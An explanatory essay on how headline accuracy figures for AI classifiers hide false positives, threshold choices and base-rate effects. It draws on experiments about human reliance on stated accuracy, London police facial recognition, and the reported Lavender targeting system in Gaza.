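# How headline accuracy figures for AI systems reshape what decision makers count as error

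## What an accuracy figure counts and what it leaves out

Many AI systems sort cases into those that need action and those that do not. A hospital program scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a moderation system marks posts that may break a platform's rules, and a camera compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. The people who approve and oversee such systems, including commanders, hospital managers, regulators and platform executives, seldom look at individual outputs. They usually know a system by one performance number, its headline figure, which is often called accuracy. Journalists reported, for example, that Lavender, the system the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, was about 90 percent accurate.

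Strictly, accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. Many writers also use the word loosely for other measures, and these can differ so much that two honest people can describe the same system as 90 percent right and as wrong nine times out of ten. Part of the difference is arithmetic, and the rest comes from decisions people made before counting began about what a mistake is and who judges it. Readers tend not to see those decisions once the number circulates. If the number then becomes the test that a system has to pass, those decisions also determine which mistakes anyone has to answer for.

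### Four outcomes

Suppose a screening system examines 100,000 people for a condition that 1 percent of them have, so 1,000 people have the condition and 99,000 do not. That 1 percent is the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the population being screened. Medical writers call it prevalence. The system flags 90 percent of the people who have the condition and correctly clears 90 percent of those who do not. Each person then falls into one of four groups.

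| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true positives | 9,900 false positives | 10,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 false negatives | 89,100 true negatives | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A false positive is a case that the system flags but should not have. A false negative, or miss, is a case that it should have flagged but did not. Most of the common measures divide some cells of this table by others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 measures for medical models alone, but five are enough to read most headline figures.

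| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the system gets right | 90,000 of 100,000, or 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases the system finds | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless cases the system leaves alone | 89,100 of 99,000, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases the system wrongly flags; one minus specificity | 9,900 of 99,000, or 10% |
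| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that the system rightly flagged | 900 of 10,800, or 8.3% |

The system is 90 percent accurate, yet 9,900 of its 10,800 flags are wrong. There are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so wrongly flagging 10 percent of the healthy produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90 percent of the ill. A more accurate system can have the same problem if the condition is rarer. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* describes a model with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity that screens a community for type 1 diabetes, at a base rate of about 0.55 percent. A positive result from this model is more likely to be false than true, and these figures imply between nine and ten false positives for each true one.

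Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both fractions have the same 900 people in the numerator. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish them by what people know when the system produces its score. Sensitivity is calculated among people who turn out to have the condition, which nobody knows at that point. Precision is calculated among the people the system has flagged, so a doctor or police officer who receives an alert can use it to judge how likely that alert is to be right.

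At low base rates, a system can also be highly accurate without detecting any illness. One that flags nobody is right about all 99,000 healthy people and wrong about all 1,000 ill people, which makes it 99 percent accurate, nine points higher than the system that finds 900 of the ill people. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns cardiologists that a model which puts every patient in the majority class scores well on accuracy but has no clinical value.

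### Moving the threshold

Most systems of this kind produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it triggers a flag, an alert or an action. The 90 percent figures above apply to one threshold. We can estimate the figures at other thresholds by assuming that the scores of ill and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the original table.

| Threshold | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False positives | Accuracy | Precision |
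|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | about 40,200 | 59.8% | 2.4% |
| As in the example | 900 | 100 | 9,900 | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| High | 594 | 406 | 990 | 98.6% | 37.5% |
| Very high | 299 | 701 | 99 | 99.2% | 75.1% |

Every row shows the same model at a different setting. Accuracy rises with each row, and so does the number of ill people the system misses. A manager who chose the setting by accuracy would choose the last one, which misses seven in ten ill people.

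One common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), stays the same in every row of the example, at about 0.965. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't change from row to row, it is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but of little help to someone who wants to know how many alerts will be wrong.

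The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the output would then advise a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether events given a probability of, say, 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23 percent more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. These statisticians think no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

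### The choices behind a headline figure

Anyone who produces such a figure must therefore decide what counts as an error, who supplies the right answers, which cases go into the test, where to set the threshold, which total to divide the errors by, and whether to weight all errors equally. The other five choices are harder to see in the finished figure than the threshold, which we have already discussed.

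What counts as an error depends on what the system is supposed to detect, which often nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe this problem with two terms from the social sciences. A construct is the abstract thing of interest, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. An operationalisation is the observable stand-in that people measure instead. COMPAS, a risk tool in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so any accuracy figure based on that definition measures how well the tool predicts arrests. The definition counts someone who commits a crime and escapes arrest as a non-offender, and someone whom the police arrest by mistake as an offender.

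Their other example had larger consequences for the people in it. American health systems use models to choose patients for extra care, and many of these models treat the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with the same past needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one such model, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. A model like this can predict cost very well and still pass over a sick patient whose care has cost little. That patient is counted as a true negative, and checking the prediction against the cost records won't change that.

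The right answers used to score a system come from a reference standard, such as a laboratory result, a panel of doctors or an officer's check of someone's papers. This standard is also called ground truth, though most standards are less certain than that name suggests. In 2018 and 2019 two academics observed six London police trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a likely match. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) reports that, of 42 matches, the academics could say "with absolute confidence" that eight were right. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* turned this into the error rate in its title, which is fair only if the 34 matches they could not confirm as right were all wrong.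 Anyone calculating an error rate has to decide how to count such unresolved cases.

Checking one system against another is a weak test of either. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrest records, but that this agreement would prove little because all the tools share the flaw of relying on those records. The same worry applies when one language model grades another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using Jacobs and Wallach's criteria.

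Accuracy figures also depend on the sample. In the ADNEX test, 49 percent of the tumours were malignant. At the usual threshold the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, for a precision of 72 percent. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same where 1 tumour in 100 is malignant, precision would drop below 3 percent. In practice they may change too, so even that calculation is optimistic about how well test results apply in other settings. An average over a sample can also hide who bears the errors. Of ten people whom London's facial recognition cameras wrongly matched in the year to September 2025, eight were from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is a reasonable point about ten cases, but it also means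 the figures cannot show that the errors fall evenly.

London's police cameras also show how an error rate depends on the denominator, the total by which the errors are divided. For the trials with 42 matches, the Metropolitan Police preferred to divide by every face the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1 percent, as Police Professional reported. The force still counts this way. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the false alert rate at 0.0003 percent of more than three million faces, and offers it as proof that the technology is "both effective and accurate". POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the number of alerts as 2,077, of which 2,067 were true. About half a percent of the alerts were therefore wrong, so the system does well by either measure.

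The British Transport Police tried the same kind of camera at London railway stations in 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, reports that by June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is also an error rate of 0.0003 percent per face, the same as the other force's, although nearly all of that force's alerts were right and the transport police's only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that after more than 500,000 faces had been scanned, at a cost of £320,000, there was still one false match and no arrest directly from the technology. The error rate per face had by then fallen to 0.0002 percent. The trial shows that a system can have a tiny error rate per face and still find nobody, but it does not show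 that the cameras match faces badly, because one alert is too few to estimate precision from.

In the screening example, the 9,900 people wrongly flagged are likewise 91.7 percent of flags but 9.9 percent of everyone screened. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published its moderation mistakes both as a share of everything posted and as a share of everything removed. Neither kind of rate counts misses as errors, which for the police cameras are people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert.

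The last choice is how much each error matters. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, which is almost never right in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues show that a decision threshold already implies a set of weights. Doctors who recommend advanced ovarian surgery whenever the probability of cancer reaches 10 percent accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. They are therefore treating the benefit of a necessary operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. The clinicians the statisticians consulted, who came from several countries, gave thresholds from 5 to 40 percent, which imply accepting anywhere from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to 1.5. Reasonable experts' weights thus differ by more than a factor of ten, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whose were used.

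The screening system would fail the nine-to-one standard, since it produces eleven false flags for each true one. ADNEX has a lower accuracy, 79 percent, but does far better, with 164 false positives for 414 true ones and 20 missed cancers. Accuracy can also mislead the people who build models. When the statisticians corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the patients better, its accuracy at the 10 percent threshold went down.

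### From describing a system to defining good performance

These choices matter more because a headline figure tends to become more than a description that readers can question and discount. Social scientists have two bodies of work on why this happens.

A measure is valid if it captures what people take it to capture. Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that his teaching changed that much. Validity is more demanding, and they divide it into seven aspects. Some are technical, such as whether the measure covers the whole construct, agrees with established measures, or accidentally picks up something else, as the cost models picked up access to care. They treat validity as a matter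 of degree, so a measure can be good enough for one use and poor for another.

The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measure. Samuel Messick proposed it in 1987, and *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes it as the broadest aspect because it covers unintended effects on society as well as intended ones. It fits a little awkwardly with the others, since misusing a thermometer's reading doesn't make the thermometer wrong. But many of the measures at issue here exist only to support a decision, and it seems odd to certify those measures while ignoring what decision makers do with them.

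The other body of work concerns reactivity, which is when people change their conduct because someone is measuring it. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the U.S. News rankings. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, because those scores fed the ranking, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment figure. Nobody had decided that high entrance scores made a good law school, but a school that didn't pursue them risked a lower rank.

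Theodore Porter, a historian of science, traces how numbers acquire that kind of force in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance". Officials who must answer to strangers and rivals can't rely on judgement as small groups who know one another can, so they need something that looks the same whoever does the calculation. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. People had long expected public works to be worth more than they cost, and the Corps had long calculated this loosely. An act of 1936 turned that rough calculation into a condition for building, requiring a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one before any flood-control project could go ahead. The argument then moved to what could count as a benefit. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency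 used different methods and reached contradictory results, and their dispute lasted more than a decade.

An accuracy requirement for an AI system invites similar behaviour. Suppose a health authority asked for 95 percent accuracy from the screening system above. Its developers could quickly comply, without any bad faith, by raising the threshold. On the bell curves used earlier, the number of missed patients, which the requirement does not separately limit, would rise from 100 to about 180. British actuaries foresaw a related danger in the nineteenth century, when Parliament wanted a fixed procedure for judging whether insurance companies were sound. They warned that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors", a phrase that *Book review* (2024), on the blog Surfing Complexity, quotes from *Trust in Numbers*. A bad rule affects every firm at once, not just the firms inspected by one person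 with bad judgement.

The actuaries also had an interest in being left alone, and the case for numbers starts there. Overseers without figures fall back on anecdote, such as the vendor's demonstration or the one patient everybody remembers. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay against the cult of measurement, concedes that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal experience. Porter himself does not oppose rules. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview, Porter and Florin discuss a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter says such officials may favour people near to them, and that the arrangement is especially bad for anyone they see as different.

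Human error often goes uncounted. An officer who scans a crowd from memory leaves no record of the faces he considered, so nobody can calculate his false positive rate. A camera system logs its alerts, which allowed outsiders to compare the police's 0.1 percent figure with the eight confirmed matches out of 42. The Corps of Engineers' benefit figures were open to challenge in the same way. Railways and electricity companies that disliked its projects attacked the figures in public hearings, asking about sampling methods and interest rates. By Porter's account they won few of these disputes, but the Corps had to explain its methods in detail, which it had never needed to do while it relied on discretion.

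## Experiments on how stated accuracy changes reliance on a system

The railway and electricity companies that disputed the Corps of Engineers' figures knew which questions to ask about them, but most people who work with an AI system see only its headline accuracy figure and its outputs. Since about 2019, researchers have tested how this figure affects people's reliance on the system. In the simplest design, everyone sees the same outputs, and the researchers vary only the accuracy they state and count how often people follow the system.

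Psychologists had already described two opposing tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when there is good reason to think it wrong. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A high accuracy figure might strengthen automation bias, or a few visible errors might cancel the figure's effect.

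### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the experiments that several later teams built on. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read about a real speed date, including how one person had rated the other's looks and intelligence. They guessed whether the rater wanted a second date, saw a model's guess, and could then change their own. After 20 dates, they learned how many they and the model had each got right, but not which ones, and then did 20 more.

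In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions. The researchers gave one group no accuracy figure and told the others that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases. All four figures were true, because the team had built four models that scored those accuracies in testing but made the same predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment.

The researchers measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of people's final answers that match the model's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopted the model's answer. Switching is the better measure of reliance because people can agree with a model without being influenced by it.

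Before the feedback, people in the 90 and 95 percent groups followed the model more often than the other groups did. The 60 and 70 percent groups behaved much like the group that was given no figure. Stated accuracy explained only about 6 percent of the variation between people in how often they switched to the model's answer. After everyone learned from one line of feedback that the model had scored 80 percent on the first 20 dates, that share fell by about three quarters, to 1.4 percent. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

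Two further experiments also varied the feedback people received about the model's accuracy. In the first, 757 people were told that the model was either 60 or 90 percent accurate. When it then scored 100 percent, the group told 90 percent still followed it more. When it scored 55 percent, there was no longer a detectable difference between the groups. The last experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the stated figures (50 and 90 percent), and the higher figure still had an effect after the model scored 55 percent.

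People who were told the model was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent agreed with it slightly more than before. They also switched to its predictions more often, but that increase was too small to be sure of. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggested that this happened because people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on the first 20 dates. People can therefore come to rely more on a system that falls short of its advertised accuracy, as long as it outperforms them. This did not hold when the shortfall was large. People who were told 90 percent and saw 55 percent did not follow the model more, even if they had scored below 55 percent themselves.

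Following a model that does better than you is sensible, but twenty cases are weak evidence that it does. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score 80 percent or less on about 13 percent of sets of that size, so chance would lead some people to underrate a good model and others to overrate a mediocre one.

### Confidence scores and analogies

An overall accuracy figure doesn't help much in deciding which outputs to doubt. Many models can give a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and put such a score beside every prediction. Some participants saw only scores between 50 and 80 percent, and others saw only scores above 80. The model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, and the accuracy participants then observed was 55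 or 95 percent.

The stated accuracy still affected reliance. Among people whose model was about to score 55 percent, those told it was 90 percent accurate switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often before the feedback than those told 60 percent. Higher confidence scores raised people's own estimates of the chance that a prediction was right by 7.2 points, but any effect on their behavior was small and uncertain. The table gives the effects after the feedback, as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

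| What differed between groups | Belief that predictions were right | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores, low or high | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy, 60% or 90% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10, uncertain |
| Observed accuracy, 55% or 95% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores changed what people believed about the predictions more than either kind of accuracy did, but hardly changed whether people followed the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. If so, people had some reason to be wary of the scores, because for three of the four models a high score was only weakly related to being right. Each participant saw either only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment couldn't test whether people use the scores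 to pick out doubtful cases. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Rechkemmer and Yin cite, found that people follow a model more on cases where it is more confident.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people make poor use of accuracy figures because they don't grasp what a percentage means in practice. In the experiment, 281 online workers accepted or rejected ten loan applications, saw a system's advice, and could then decide again. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. The last group read the same figure with an analogy, for instance that this is about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

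Neither the figure nor the analogies detectably changed how often people followed the advice. People familiar with the subject of their analogy rated their understanding of the system higher, but the researchers had no objective test of whether they understood it better. The analogy group made the fewest correct decisions, 48 percent against 54 and 55 percent in the other groups. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so always following its advice would have beaten all three averages. In a follow-up, 248 people each worked with all three analogies, and which one they saw made no difference to their reliance.

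He and colleagues think the participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. They did not measure this, but it fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after learning how badly they had done. Their finding also conflicts less with that experiment than it first appears to, because 75 percent is close to the 70 percent that had made no difference there. By their reading, even 90 or 95 percent had raised agreement only from about 75 to about 80 percent. It seems that a stated accuracy has to be high to influence people much. The 90 percent that journalists reported for Lavender is in that range. A figure of 75 percent may leave people relying on their own judgement even when the system's is better, which is also a serious mistake.

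### Right advice and wrong advice

Relying more on a system can improve decisions. The best case for stating accuracy comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Without help, they were right 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seeing a model's verdict raised this to 61.9 percent. Adding a sentence that truthfully stated the model's accuracy as about 87 percent raised it nearly 13 points further, to 74.6 percent. Participants would have done better still by always accepting the verdict.

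Lai and Tan then gave other groups false figures. People who read that the model was 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more than people who read no figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10. The speed-dating experiment, with about 400 people per figure compared with Lai and Tan's 80, found no such effect for 60 percent, so stating a figure may not always increase reliance. In both experiments, people barely distinguished one low figure from another.

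Neither result shows what happens when a system is wrong, and those cases matter most to anyone whose job is to catch errors. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) examined them directly. Its 175 adult participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the model's recommendations were wrong.

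| Advice from the model | Correct answers, animals | Correct answers, crowds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Right | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong | 21.9% | 35.4% |

Most people could answer the crowd questions correctly by themselves, but about half of them abandoned the right answer after receiving wrong advice. The researchers also offered short videos about the model's training data, its design, its measured accuracy and the prediction at hand. People who had these videos followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The increases were small, between 2 and 8 percentage points, and only the largest, on the crowd questions when people had to watch every video, was clearly more than chance.

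The accuracy figures in the videos ranged from 72 to 93 percent, but people did not follow the model more on tasks with higher figures. That differs from the speed-dating results. One possible reason is that the figure was less prominent here, appearing in one video out of four, while Yin and colleagues repeated theirs beside every prediction.

The design may also make participants look more gullible than they were. The figures in the videos came from ordinary test images, but participants saw a selection on which the model was wrong half the time, and nobody told them. Following a model with a measured accuracy of 93 percent is reasonable given that information. The mistake is applying a figure from one set of cases to a much harder set, and people using a system whose performance has dropped since it was tested are in the same position.

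The 19 participants who knew the most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most of the others, but they still followed much of it.

Seeing how a model works might protect people from its errors better than any accuracy figure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some could see the formula behind them. One apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, was included to test whether people would catch a mistake. Because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, the model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high.

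In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem. Those who saw the simplest version estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly what the model predicted. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated the prices before seeing the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

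The result from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that giving people more general information about a system is a poor substitute for pointing them to the cases where it is likely to fail. They did not vary stated accuracy, so the result bears only indirectly on headline figures.

### When people don't learn which outputs were wrong

Research on algorithm aversion partly supports the idea that people readily give up on systems that make mistakes. If they did, an inflated accuracy figure would do little harm, because experience would soon correct it. Yin and colleagues cite Dietvorst's experiments and a simulated factory in which Yu and colleagues found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did. But they also cite experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people preferred advice they believed came from an algorithm to advice from a human expert.

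The speed-dating participants followed the model more after learning that it had got 4 of the 20 dates wrong. This may be because, unlike Dietvorst's participants, they saw only the model's total score and not its individual mistakes, saw their own lower score beside it, and could overrule the model whenever they liked. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2016 that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output.

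Aversion limits overreliance, but only if people find out about the system's errors, and many overseers don't. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a college can't see how a student it turned away would have done.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people judge a model when they get little feedback on its performance. They asked 301 people to judge 20 speed dates. According to a pilot study, most people felt sure of their answers on these dates, although the majority answer was wrong on 6 of them. Each of three groups saw predictions from a different model. All three models were right on 14 of the 20 dates, but they matched the majority answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them. The groups then judged ten harder dates, for which they all saw the same predictions.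 Nobody received any feedback.

People followed the model more on the harder dates if it had agreed with them earlier. They also thought it was more accurate, although all three models had performed equally well. The difference in switching between the lowest and highest agreement groups was 0.49 on the scale used in the table of confidence scores, a medium-sized effect. People followed the model that agreed with them more often, whether its predictions were right or wrong. Without feedback, people appear to judge a model by how often it agrees with them. An overseer who does this will think highly of a system that shares their mistakes and poorly of one that could have corrected them.

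In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers disclosed the model's score on the first 20 dates, which was 50 or 80 percent. That score influenced how much people relied on the model, and the model's earlier agreement with them no longer had a detectable effect. This is a good argument for giving overseers an accuracy figure, since it replaces a worse measure. But an overseer's confidence that an output is wrong is one of the few warnings available about that particular case, and Lu and Yin caution that people who rely on a performance figure may disregard such information.

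### From reliance to the idea of error

These experiments show that a high stated accuracy can make people follow a system more, but not that it changes what people regard as an error. In each, the researchers settled the right answers in advance and did not ask participants what should count as a mistake or how many mistakes would be acceptable. None of the experiments described the same system to one group as 90 percent accurate and to another as 10 percent wrong, which would be the most direct test of whether the wording hides the errors.

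A better headline accuracy figure could plausibly lower the error rate an organisation records, because organisations often learn about a system's errors from the staff who overrule it. Suppose reviewers at first disagree with 300 of 1,000 outputs. If a better headline figure makes them 5.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the system's answer, as in the confidence experiment, they will overrule 16 or 17 fewer outputs. The recorded error rate will fall although no output has changed, and the lower rate can then be taken as evidence for the headline figure. The effect is small in this example, and no experiment described here has tested this whole sequence.

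Yin and colleagues describe a survey by Kay and colleagues (2015) in which people judged whether four imagined applications, such as electricity monitoring, were good enough. They cared more about recall than precision, by an amount that depended on the application. People cannot apply that preference when they are given only an accuracy figure. Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues (2018) that resembles a purchasing decision, in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting reoffending. Stated accuracy, the size of the training data and the source of the algorithm influenced them most. They paid less attention to whether the training data were relevant, which determines whether the accuracy figure will hold up.

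More recent work suggests that the type of error affects how many errors people catch. In 2025, Harris, Capiola and colleagues, several of them from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, asked 130 online workers to supervise a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs (*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*). Participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, 5 of which the model had labelled wrongly and marked as low confidence. Half the participants saw errors in which the model confused cats with dogs, while the other half saw errors on animals it had never learned to recognise, such as squirrels.

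The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. The sample was too small to rule out modest differences in willingness. However, people in the group with unfamiliar animals found the model's workings clearer, decided faster and corrected fewer of its mistakes. People can therefore leave more errors uncorrected with one model than with another, even when both models make the same number.

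Almost all the participants in this research were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, and most of the experiments predate the everyday use of chatbots. Professionals may be more careful, but the little evidence here is not reassuring. Suresh and colleagues cite work by Bussone and colleagues in which fuller explanations led physicians to trust a diagnostic aid more, even when its suggestions were wrong.

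*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) offers the broadest evidence for national security. In this survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not military officers, but the pattern is a reason to ask how much the people who approve a military system know about AI, as well as what accuracy figure they have seen.

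## Lavender in Gaza and the 90 percent sample

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told a journalist that the army had approved an AI program called Lavender because it checked a sample of the people Lavender flagged as suspected militants and found that about 90 percent had been flagged correctly. After that, they said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists as bombing targets without reviewing them independently. The six officers were anonymous, and the military denies much of what they said.

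### The officers' account

Abraham (2024) published the allegations in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to "incriminate" each commander by gathering evidence of his role, finding his address and establishing when he was home. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on October 7, 2023, the army extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior. It needed tens of thousands of names, but it had not routinely tracked the junior members.

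The officers said that Lavender supplied the names in this way:

1. Data staff gave the program information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
2. The program searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics.
3. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant.
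4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They judged it right about the Hamas affiliation of 90 percent of them, and the army authorised sweeping use of the lists.

From then on, officers did not have to find out why the program had flagged someone or read the raw intelligence. The program's list held 37,000 people at its peak. For a supposed junior militant, officers checked only that the target was male, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when the target entered his family home. The air force could then bomb the house if expected civilian deaths were within a set limit. One source put that limit at 15 for each junior militant in the early weeks, and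 another put it at 20.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found more detail on the scoring in a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch believes the tool he described was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with some people labelled as militants and a much larger group without labels. The program identifies what the labelled people have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they match. The training data includes no list of confirmed civilians, so staff can't calculate a false positive rate from it. To estimate one, they have to check some of the people the program flags, as the officers say they did.

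### The denial and the outside doubts

The Israeli military responded in a statement to the Guardian, available in the AI Incident Database's copy of *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

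The denial that the military makes such predictions fits poorly with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer from Unit 8200 said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". It is harder to establish whether analysts examined each target. Several news outlets carried the officers' story, but their reports were not independent of one another. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), and Ynetnews took its description of the random sampling from the Guardian.

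Fourteen months into the war, the Washington Post conducted its own interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Its article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, confirms that Lavender scored people and that the army relaxed its checks. Two sources said that analysts once needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. These accounts support much of what Abraham's sources said, but suggest that practice varied more than they described. The military told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

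The officers also disagree about dates. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war. If so, an approval that came about two weeks in can't have caused much of that bombing. Another source said the army added tens of thousands of names from Lavender a few weeks later, when its brigades entered Gaza. They may be describing different units, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes resulted from the 90 percent figure.

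Before the Lavender story, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, thought the odds of the Israeli military using such an autonomous AI were "low" (quoted in RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims*, 2024). He later wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. He still thought nobody could fully verify the reporting without access to the systems, but the number of targets the military had struck made him more inclined to believe that people were not analysing each one thoroughly.

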